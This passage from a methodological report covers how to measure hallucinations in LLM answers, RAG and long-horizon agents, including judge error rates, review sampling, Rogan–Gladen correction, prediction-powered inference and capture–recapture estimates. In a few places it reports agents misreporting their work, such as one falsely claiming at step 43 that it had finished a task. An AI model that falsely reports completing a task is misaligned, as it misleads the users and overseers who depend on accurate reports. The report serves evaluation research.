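The main results of the two chain experiments come from chains of two to four steps, in which the later agents couldn't look anything up. Working agents often take many more steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyzes 2,518 trajectories, which average 28 steps on SWE-bench's software problems and 33 on TerminalBench's command-line tasks, with some running to 200.

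Natural errors can also take longer to show than a four-step chain allows. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 619 failed trajectories from six agents that operate desktop applications. In 78.1% of the failures, the error became evident at least three steps after the step where it began, and the median delay was 17 steps. In one case, the model Kimi K3 failed to open a customer's order history at step 3, but the error became evident only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished the task.

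Hu and colleagues examined only failures, so their sample leaves out errors that the agents fixed in time, and its delays may be longer than is typical of agents' errors. The errors were also more varied than the altered figures in the finance chain, and 57.3% of them came from faulty planning or perception. The short chains show how an error can spread or fade, but their percentages are poor estimates for agents doing real tasks.

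### Can a long trajectory expose an error?

A longer trajectory also gives an error more chances to be exposed. If the lunch agent later prints name badges and gets 140, its figure of 180 is plainly wrong. A software test can fail because a function doesn't exist, and a shop's system can reject an invented order number. Suppose each later step has a 5% chance of exposing an error. An error at step 2 of a 20-step trajectory then has about a 60% chance of being exposed, but an error at step 19 has only a 5% chance.

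Agents do use such feedback. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examines successful trajectories on 36 command-line tasks. In 39% to 44% of them, depending on how the agent was trained, the agent hit an error and then repaired it. In the rest, it anticipated the problem. Because all of these trajectories succeeded, the figures don't measure how often agents fail to repair an error.

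Other results suggest that agents often fail to notice or recover from earlier errors. Hu and colleagues had agents take over trajectories that already contained an error, without telling them. At best, the agents noticed the error in 44.0% of cases and completed 25.5% of tasks within three attempts. Rereading their own work may not be enough to fix this. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, models that try to correct their reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve it and can make it worse.

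A judge is better placed than the agent to catch an early mistake, because it can read the whole trajectory after the outcome is known. The agents in Hu and colleagues' tests could see only the 20 most recent screenshots, so evidence of an early mistake could drop out of view.

But a judge that detects a contradiction may miss the earlier error that led to it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent has to identify a snooker match from a list of clues and chooses the wrong one in the first of eight segments. In the seventh, it uses the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a clue about the loser. Most of the simpler judging methods flagged only this contradiction, although the annotators had marked four segments as errors. Those judges would correctly count the trajectory as hallucinated but report only one of the four erroneous segments and miss the original error.

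If an agent reads every tool result correctly but invents a detail in its final report, there is also no later evidence to expose the error.

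## How should hallucinations be measured in these settings?

A sound measurement needs a random sample of natural outputs, labels that people and judges produce independently, and a blind review that covers agreements as well as disagreements. The reviewed sample can then correct a judge's reported rate on a much larger set of outputs, provided both come from the same setting. The procedure has seven steps:

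1. Write down what counts as a hallucination and what evidence can settle the question.
2. Choose the unit to count, which can be a claim, a span, an answer, a step or a trajectory.
3. Draw outputs at random from those the system produces in normal use.
4. Have people and several judges label them without seeing each other's verdicts.
5. Review all the disagreements, or a random share of known size, along with a random sample of the agreements.
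6. Hide from the reviewers who gave which verdict and whether anyone disagreed.
7. After the reviewers give a first verdict, show them the judges' reasons for a random half of the outputs.

### The definition and the unit

Anthropic points out in its advice on evaluating agents that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how a system should handle edge cases. A definition of hallucination should therefore say how to label the cases that people disagreed on in earlier studies, such as true statements absent from the source, reasonable inferences and invented references. It should also state whether people may consult the source alone, the web up to a certain date or the full log of an agent's tools. Annotators, judges and reviewers need the same rules. Otherwise, if reviewers apply a stricter standard, the differences will look like errors in the original labels.

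The right unit to count depends on who will use the result. A company that wants to know how many customers received a bad answer should count answers, while a developer looking for the cause should count claims or steps. If annotators mark spans or steps, they can work out the verdict on the whole answer from those, but a verdict on the whole answer doesn't show which spans or steps were wrong. For agents, annotators also need a rule for steps that repeat an earlier error.

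A judge's recall must be measured in the same unit as the rate it is used to correct. In *Catching One in Five*, which concerns an agent that takes food orders, the automatic check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch, but its reported failure rate was per conversation. One recurring problem can affect dozens of conversations and another only a few, so a recall of 22% for problems can't be used to correct a rate for conversations.

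### Collecting the labels

Hallucinations should be measured in natural outputs because planted errors and filtered test sets distort both the measured rate of hallucination and the judges' error rates. If hallucinations are rare, researchers can include extra outputs that seem likely to contain them, as long as they record each output's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in models' responses, shows how people and judges can label in parallel. It recruited 44 native speakers from four countries to mark errors, while two LLM judges marked the same responses in the same format. One annotator then checked the spans that another had marked, and both checked the judges' spans. This can catch errors that a judge found and the people missed, but nobody rechecks text that neither the people nor the judges marked.

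The purpose of using several judges is to find more outputs to review, not to hold a vote, so a flag from any one judge should be enough to trigger a review. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but shared misconceptions could also lead a majority of judges to the same mistake.

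For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in code, researchers labeled 138 responses without seeing the judge's output. They then re-examined every label that disagreed with the judge, but none that agreed. Against the revised labels, the judge had a recall of 93% and a precision of 89%. As in discrepant analysis, this kind of review can raise the judge's agreement with the labels but can't lower it, so it would help to publish the scores against the first labels too.

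### Reviewing the agreements

Suppose annotators and a judge label 1,000 answers and agree on 850. Reviewers check the 150 disputed answers and a random 100 of the 850 agreed ones. In three of those 100, they find a hallucination that both the annotators and the judge missed. That rate suggests about 25 such answers among the 850 (0.03 × 850).

Without random selection, these reviews would establish very little. Three of the 850 answers certainly contain a missed hallucination and 97 don't, but nobody has checked the other 750, so the total could be anything from 3 to 753. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives bounds of this kind and distinguishes them from confidence intervals, which depend on random sampling. With a share p in a random sample of n, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for small shares, is

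[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For p = 0.03 and n = 100, the interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, or from about 9 to 72 of the 850 answers. It is slightly too wide because the formula does not account for the sample covering more than a tenth of the answers.

That is still too uncertain for most purposes. Suppose the annotators and the judge together found 150 real hallucinations, of which the judge flagged 120. The judge's recall appears to be 80%, but if everyone missed another 25 hallucinations, it falls to 69%. Given the interval for the number missed, recall could be anywhere from 54% to 75%, and prevalence anywhere from 16% to 22%. Estimating the number missed to within about nine answers would require roughly 480 reviews, more than half of the agreed answers.

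Finding no missed hallucinations in 100 reviews wouldn't settle the matter either. When a random sample of n contains no errors, the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on the error rate at about 3/n. For 100 reviews that limit is 3%, which is still compatible with 25 missed hallucinations.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) applied this kind of check to an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark. After two rounds of labeling by language models, 1,400 tasks had undisputed labels. Pairs of reviewers examined 90 of these tasks without seeing the labels or the models' reports, and they changed two labels. The sample deliberately overrepresented tasks that the models had labeled inconsistent, and both errors came from a group of only 149 tasks. The raw error rate of 2.2% is therefore too high. Weighting each group by its size gives 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels. The upper limit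 on one group's error rate was still 7.5%, because the sample included so few of its tasks.

It makes sense to sample the answers that everyone passed separately from those that everyone flagged, since only the first group can contain missed hallucinations. Reviewers also miss some, so if they find 60% of the hidden hallucinations, the estimate of 25 should be raised to about 42. Cecil and Freedman's first annotators found only about a fifth of the errors in medical answers, so a quick second reading of the agreed answers would help little. Reviewers need enough time to look up each claim.

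### Measuring the influence of the judges' reasons

Reviewers should receive the disputed and agreed answers in mixed order, with the evidence but no labels. That way, the judges' reasons can't influence the reviewers' first verdicts or the estimate based on them.

The reviewers next recheck every answer and may change their verdicts. They see the judges' reasons for a random half of the answers but not for the other half. Suppose they change 20% of their verdicts on disputed answers after reading the reasons and 5% after rechecking without them. Reading the reasons then raises the rate of changed verdicts by about 15 percentage points. With 75 disputed answers in each half, the 95% interval for that effect is about 5 to 25 points, so a study of this size would detect a strong influence but could easily miss a weak one.

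A reviewer may be right to change a verdict after reading a judge's reason, because the reason can point to a real error that the reviewer overlooked. A second reviewer who sees the evidence but not the judge's reasons can check the answers where the verdict changed.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Once reviewers have reliably labeled a sample, those labels can be used to correct the judge's reported hallucination rate on a larger set. One way is to estimate the judge's recall r and false-alarm rate f from the sample, then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction, prevalence = (reported rate − f)/(r − f).

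Lee and colleagues also give a formula for its uncertainty. They write it for the share of correct answers, but it converts easily. Let R be the reported rate on N outputs, π the estimated prevalence, and H and C the numbers of hallucinated and clean outputs in the reviewed sample. Then

variance ≈ [R(1 − R)/N + π²r(1 − r)/H + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/C] / (r − f)².

The first term shrinks as the judge labels more outputs, which costs little. The other two shrink only when people label more outputs, so more judge labels can't make up for a small human sample.

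The correction assumes that r is larger than f, and that both are the same in the reviewed sample as in the outputs being corrected. Even when r is larger, the difference can be too small for the result to be useful. The formula divides by r − f, known as Youden's J, so a small J magnifies any error in the reported rate. In the biology comparison by Fiedler, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where the interval included zero. At 0.09, an error of one point in the reported rate becomes an error of about 11 points after correction.

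The estimate can also be negative if the judge flags fewer outputs than its false-alarm rate predicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces such estimates with zero. It also accounts for the similarity between items from the same source, which the variance formula ignores. It calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole scientific papers instead of single comparisons between reviews. The equivalent for agents is to resample whole trajectories, because 30 steps from one trajectory carry less information than 30 steps from different ones.

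Statistical correction cannot help when the reported rate is zero. The reported rate in *Catching One in Five* was zero because the company's pass-or-fail check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, and ignored the judge's scores. In a later set of 220 conversations, the check passed all 220, although the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125. Reading the judge's raw output revealed these suspected bugs.

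The choice of which answers people review can also bias estimates of a judge's errors. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) warns that its estimates don't describe the whole population, because the judge's verdicts helped determine which responses people labeled. Reviewing all the disputes but only some of the agreements causes the same problem unless researchers weight each reviewed answer by the number of answers it represents. In the example of 1,000 answers, each reviewed agreement represents 8.5 answers and each dispute represents one.

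### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's rate without estimating r and f. It measures how far the judge's rate is from the human rate on a random sample, then adds that difference to the judge's rate on the remaining answers. Suppose a judge flags 20% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 other answers from the same source, it flags 18%, but people find hallucinations in 21%. The judge's rate was 3 percentage points too low on the sample, so the PPI estimate is 23%.

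A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

prevalence = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample).

PPI++ weights the judge's verdicts by λ. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ is lower when the judge's verdicts carry little information, so PPI++ relies less on a poor judge.

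*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the labeled items are drawn at random from the same population. The table applies the paper's formulas, and the variance formula above, to a judge with r = 0.8 and f = 0.05, when the true prevalence is 20%, people label 200 answers and the judge labels 10,000 others.

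| Method | 95% interval | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 5.5 points | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 5.0 points | 246 |
| PPI | ± 4.0 points | 385 |
| PPI++ | ± 3.7 points | 446 |

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, 10,000 verdicts from a fairly good judge improve an estimate only as much as 46 more human labels would. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between models' answers, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was good enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

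Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula that shows in advance whether a judge is worth using with PPI++. If n of N outputs have human labels, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, the result is as precise as

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

human labels. The judge in the table has a ρ² of 0.56, which gives the 446. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2.

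Arawjo also recommends at least 30 random human labels for each system under comparison. That may be enough when errors are common, but if 3% of answers contain a hallucination, a sample of 30 will include about one. Researchers must also tune the judge on separate data. If they adjust its prompt after reading where it disagrees with the sample's human labels, the judge will do better on those answers than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

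The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a yes-or-no judge had an agreement score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Tests on its uncorrected verdicts reported a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) depends on choosing at random which outputs people label, and most versions also assume that researchers fix the sampling plan beforehand. If earlier labels influence which outputs people label next, the usual confidence intervals may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for ranking models when labels are collected this way.

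### Why error rates from summaries can't correct other settings

Measuring a judge once on summaries and reusing the result for RAG or agents would save a lot of labeling. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction allows this if only the prevalence of hallucinations changes, but prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not. If the judge's error rates also change, both methods fail.

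Take a judge that has r = 0.8 and f = 0.05 on summaries, 20% of which contain a hallucination. Its misses and false alarms cancel out there, so PPI finds no bias to correct. The table shows what happens when someone uses the summary labels to correct the judge's rate in two invented settings:

| New setting | True prevalence | Judge's reported rate | PPI estimate | Rogan–Gladen estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
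| More hallucinations, same error rates | 50% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Same prevalence, but f rises to 0.2 | 20% | 32% | 32% | 36% |

In the second setting, the Rogan–Gladen correction makes an already inaccurate estimate worse, because it counts the extra false alarms as real hallucinations and then scales them up. This setting is the more realistic one, since Bar-Shalom and colleagues' judge raised few false alarms on summaries and many more on answers to questions.

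*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared its judge with human labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge agreed with the labels on 95.3% of answers. It caught almost all of the wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of the right ones. The paper states that this result doesn't establish the judge's accuracy on LongFact, another question-answering dataset, which asks for long answers and supplies no reference answers.

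Reusing a judge's error rates might still work if they are stable, but checking this requires human labels from each new setting. Fiedler makes the same point about reusing error rates across models, and concludes that part of the promised saving disappears. Labels collected to check the old error rates can just as well be used to estimate new ones.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Capture–recapture, a method for counting wild animals, estimates the missed hallucinations without reviewing the agreed answers. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, describes the version that the mathematician George Pólya suggested for proofreaders in 1975. One reader finds a errors, another finds b, and c errors are on both lists. The first reader found a share c/b of the second reader's errors. If the two worked independently, the first reader should also have found about that share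 of all errors, so

total errors ≈ ab/c, and errors missed by both ≈ (a − c)(b − c)/c.

Suppose that, of the 150 known hallucinations in the 1,000 answers, the annotators found 90, the judge found 120, and both found 60. The formula then estimates a total of 180, which leaves about 30 that neither found. This is close to the 25 from the random sample and needed no extra reviews.

The two estimates agree in this example only by coincidence. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study of deaths in Gaza, sets out the method's assumptions. For hallucinations, these are that the set of outputs doesn't change, every hallucination is equally easy to find, the two readers work independently, and nobody makes mistakes matching the two lists.

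Some hallucinations are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 100 plain ones, of which each reader finds 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which each finds 20%. Even if the readers work independently, each finds 110, and about 85 of those are found by both. The formula then estimates a total of 142 instead of 200, which implies that the readers missed about seven hallucinations when they actually missed 65.

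If an error found by one reader is more likely to be found by another, the estimate is generally too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of methods for counting cases of disease, therefore recommends at least three sources of information. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models, especially the more accurate ones, often make the same mistakes, so adding a second LLM judge may not help much.

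The method's confidence interval does not reveal this problem. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied capture–recapture to two automatic searches of 2,000 betting markets. One search flagged 49 markets, the other 56, and 30 appeared in both. With a small-sample adjustment, the estimated total was 91 and the interval ran from 78 to 104. The paper nevertheless treats the estimate as a diagnostic, not a total, because the two searches probably tended to find the same markets.

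Matching errors can instead make the estimated total too large. If two people mark the same error with different spans, a strict rule may count it as two errors, which makes c too small. Two annotators of Schmidtová and colleagues' hotel highlights had an overlap score of 0.20 under a strict matching rule and 0.34 under a looser one. The method is therefore safer to use on whole answers than on spans. The two lists must also contain only confirmed hallucinations, since false alarms would inflate a and b.

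*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes a design from medical statistics that guarantees the two lists are independent, because researchers draw the second as a random sample without regard to the first. For hallucinations, researchers would carefully review a random sample of all outputs, whatever the judges had decided. The sample gives a valid estimate by itself, and combining it with the first list can make the estimate much more precise.

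Without such a sample, capture–recapture works best as an inexpensive warning. A large estimate of missed hallucinations, after careful matching, is a good reason to distrust the labels, but a small estimate is not evidence that they are reliable.

### Additional checks for question answering

When questions have short answers, researchers have to audit the reference answers as well as the models' replies. The audit should include questions that models appear to get right, because sampling only apparent failures exaggerates the share of reference answers that are wrong. Auditors should find the answer themselves before they see the reference answer.

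Evaluators should also record other acceptable forms of each answer. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), two people graded 60 replies without seeing the judge's decisions. The judge hadn't accepted any wrong replies, but it had rejected 10 of the 26 correct ones. These 10 differed from the stored answer only in wording, in the name used for something or in the unit of measurement.

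Reporting results with and without the questionable stored answers shows how much those answers affect the results. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reran its comparisons after removing cases that annotators considered flawed. The main differences kept their direction, but two of them, both for the model Gemma, were no longer statistically significant, partly because fewer cases remained.

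Long answers usually have no reference answer to be checked against, so reviewers have to search the web. They should save each page they rely on, with the date. Otherwise nobody can tell whether two reviewers disagreed about a claim or found different pages. They also need a label for claims they can neither confirm nor refute, because otherwise they would have to mark those claims as correct or hallucinated without enough evidence.

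### Additional checks for RAG

RAG evaluations should score retrieval and faithfulness separately. The retrieval score measures whether the documents contain the necessary facts and whether those facts are correct and current, while the faithfulness score measures whether the answer follows from the documents. Atasoy and colleagues note that hallucinations can occur even when the retrieved evidence is correct, so a good retrieval score is weak evidence that the answer is faithful.

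Reviewers should give both scores to the same answers and also record whether each answer is true:

| | Documents are right and sufficient | Documents are wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful answer | Normally true | Possibly false, and the search step needs fixing |
| Unfaithful answer | The model added or changed something | The model may have guessed, corrected the documents or made a new error |

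A single hallucination rate would combine these cases, although they need different fixes. Checking truth separately from faithfulness also shows how many unfaithful answers add only true claims. The judge and the reviewers must see the same complete documents as the model.

### Additional checks for agents

For agents, the evidence is the log, which should contain every tool's input and complete result, and the state of any database or file before and after the run. Without these, a judge can't check an agent's report that a booking succeeded.

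Rule-based checks can settle many questions before an LLM judge reads the output. A program can confirm that a function exists, that an order number in a tool call appeared earlier in the log, or that a database changed only when the task called for it, as in Im's test. According to Anthropic, the team behind the coding agent Bolt analyzes the code automatically, has browser agents test the finished apps, and uses LLM judges for matters such as whether the agent followed instructions.

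For the remaining errors, annotators should mark each root step and link it to the steps that depend on it. They should continue to the end of the trajectory, because it can contain several unrelated hallucinations. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) had annotators stop at the first wrong step, which avoids arguments about later steps that depend on it but misses any new error after it.

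Evaluations should also separate errors that are visible in one turn from those that require comparing several turns. In *Catching One in Five*, the automatic check did better on single-turn errors, such as an invented statistic, than on multi-turn errors, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered. A single recall figure for both would change with the mix of errors, even if the judge stayed the same.

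### When reviewers reasonably disagree

Some disagreements remain after careful review. Cecil and Freedman had two doctors examine each of 114 disputed sections of medical answers. The doctors agreed on 81%, but they judged almost nine in ten sections to be wrong, and two people choosing labels at random in those proportions would agree about 80% of the time. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections, compared with about 62% expected by chance. In 12% of their judgments, doctors said they needed to do more research before deciding.

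It is better to store each reviewer's verdict with the evidence behind it, instead of only the majority vote, and then publish the prevalence of hallucinations under both a strict and a lenient standard. If 15% of answers contain a hallucination under the lenient standard and 24% under the strict one, readers can choose the figure that suits their purpose. Each figure needs its own correction for the judge's errors, because the judge's recall and false-alarm rate depend on which answers count as hallucinated.

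Researchers can also score a judge against the share of reviewers who flagged an answer. If three of five reviewers flagged an answer, a judge that gives a 60% probability that it contains a hallucination matches that share exactly, although a yes-or-no score would treat the judge as unsure.

Reviewers' simple mistakes can pass for differences of opinion. A summary that misreports a number from its source is wrong, however many reviewers accept it. Reviewers who disagree should therefore see each other's evidence anonymously before anyone records the disagreement as reasonable. Cecil and Freedman's data can't be used to separate careless errors from real differences of judgment, so the low agreement between their reviewers probably reflects both.

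### What it costs

LLM judges are cheaper than human annotators. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* made 5,757 judge calls for $2.71. Its plan also required someone other than the author to label 120 outputs without a model's help, but those labels had not been collected when the paper appeared.

The time human review takes depends on the setting. Reviewers can check a summary of a short news article in minutes, but the students who validated HalluHard's judge spent about ten hours on ten research answers. At that rate, the 250 reviews in the example of 1,000 answers would take about 250 hours, or 500 if two people reviewed each answer.

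Reviewing only some of the disputes can give a more precise estimate of the number of answers with hallucinations in the same review time. Suppose that 60% of the 150 disputed answers and 3% of the 850 agreed ones contain a hallucination. Reviewing all the disputes and a random 100 agreements estimates the total with a standard error of about 14 answers. Reviewing a random 85 disputes and 165 agreements takes the same time and lowers the standard error to about 11. Reviewing every dispute is still worthwhile when the aim is to correct the dataset's labels, since a sample can't show which of the unreviewed labels are wrong.

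A team that needs only a rough rate can skip most of this. It can carefully review 200 random outputs and estimate a hallucination rate of 20% to within about 5.5 percentage points, without using an LLM judge or correcting for the judge's errors.
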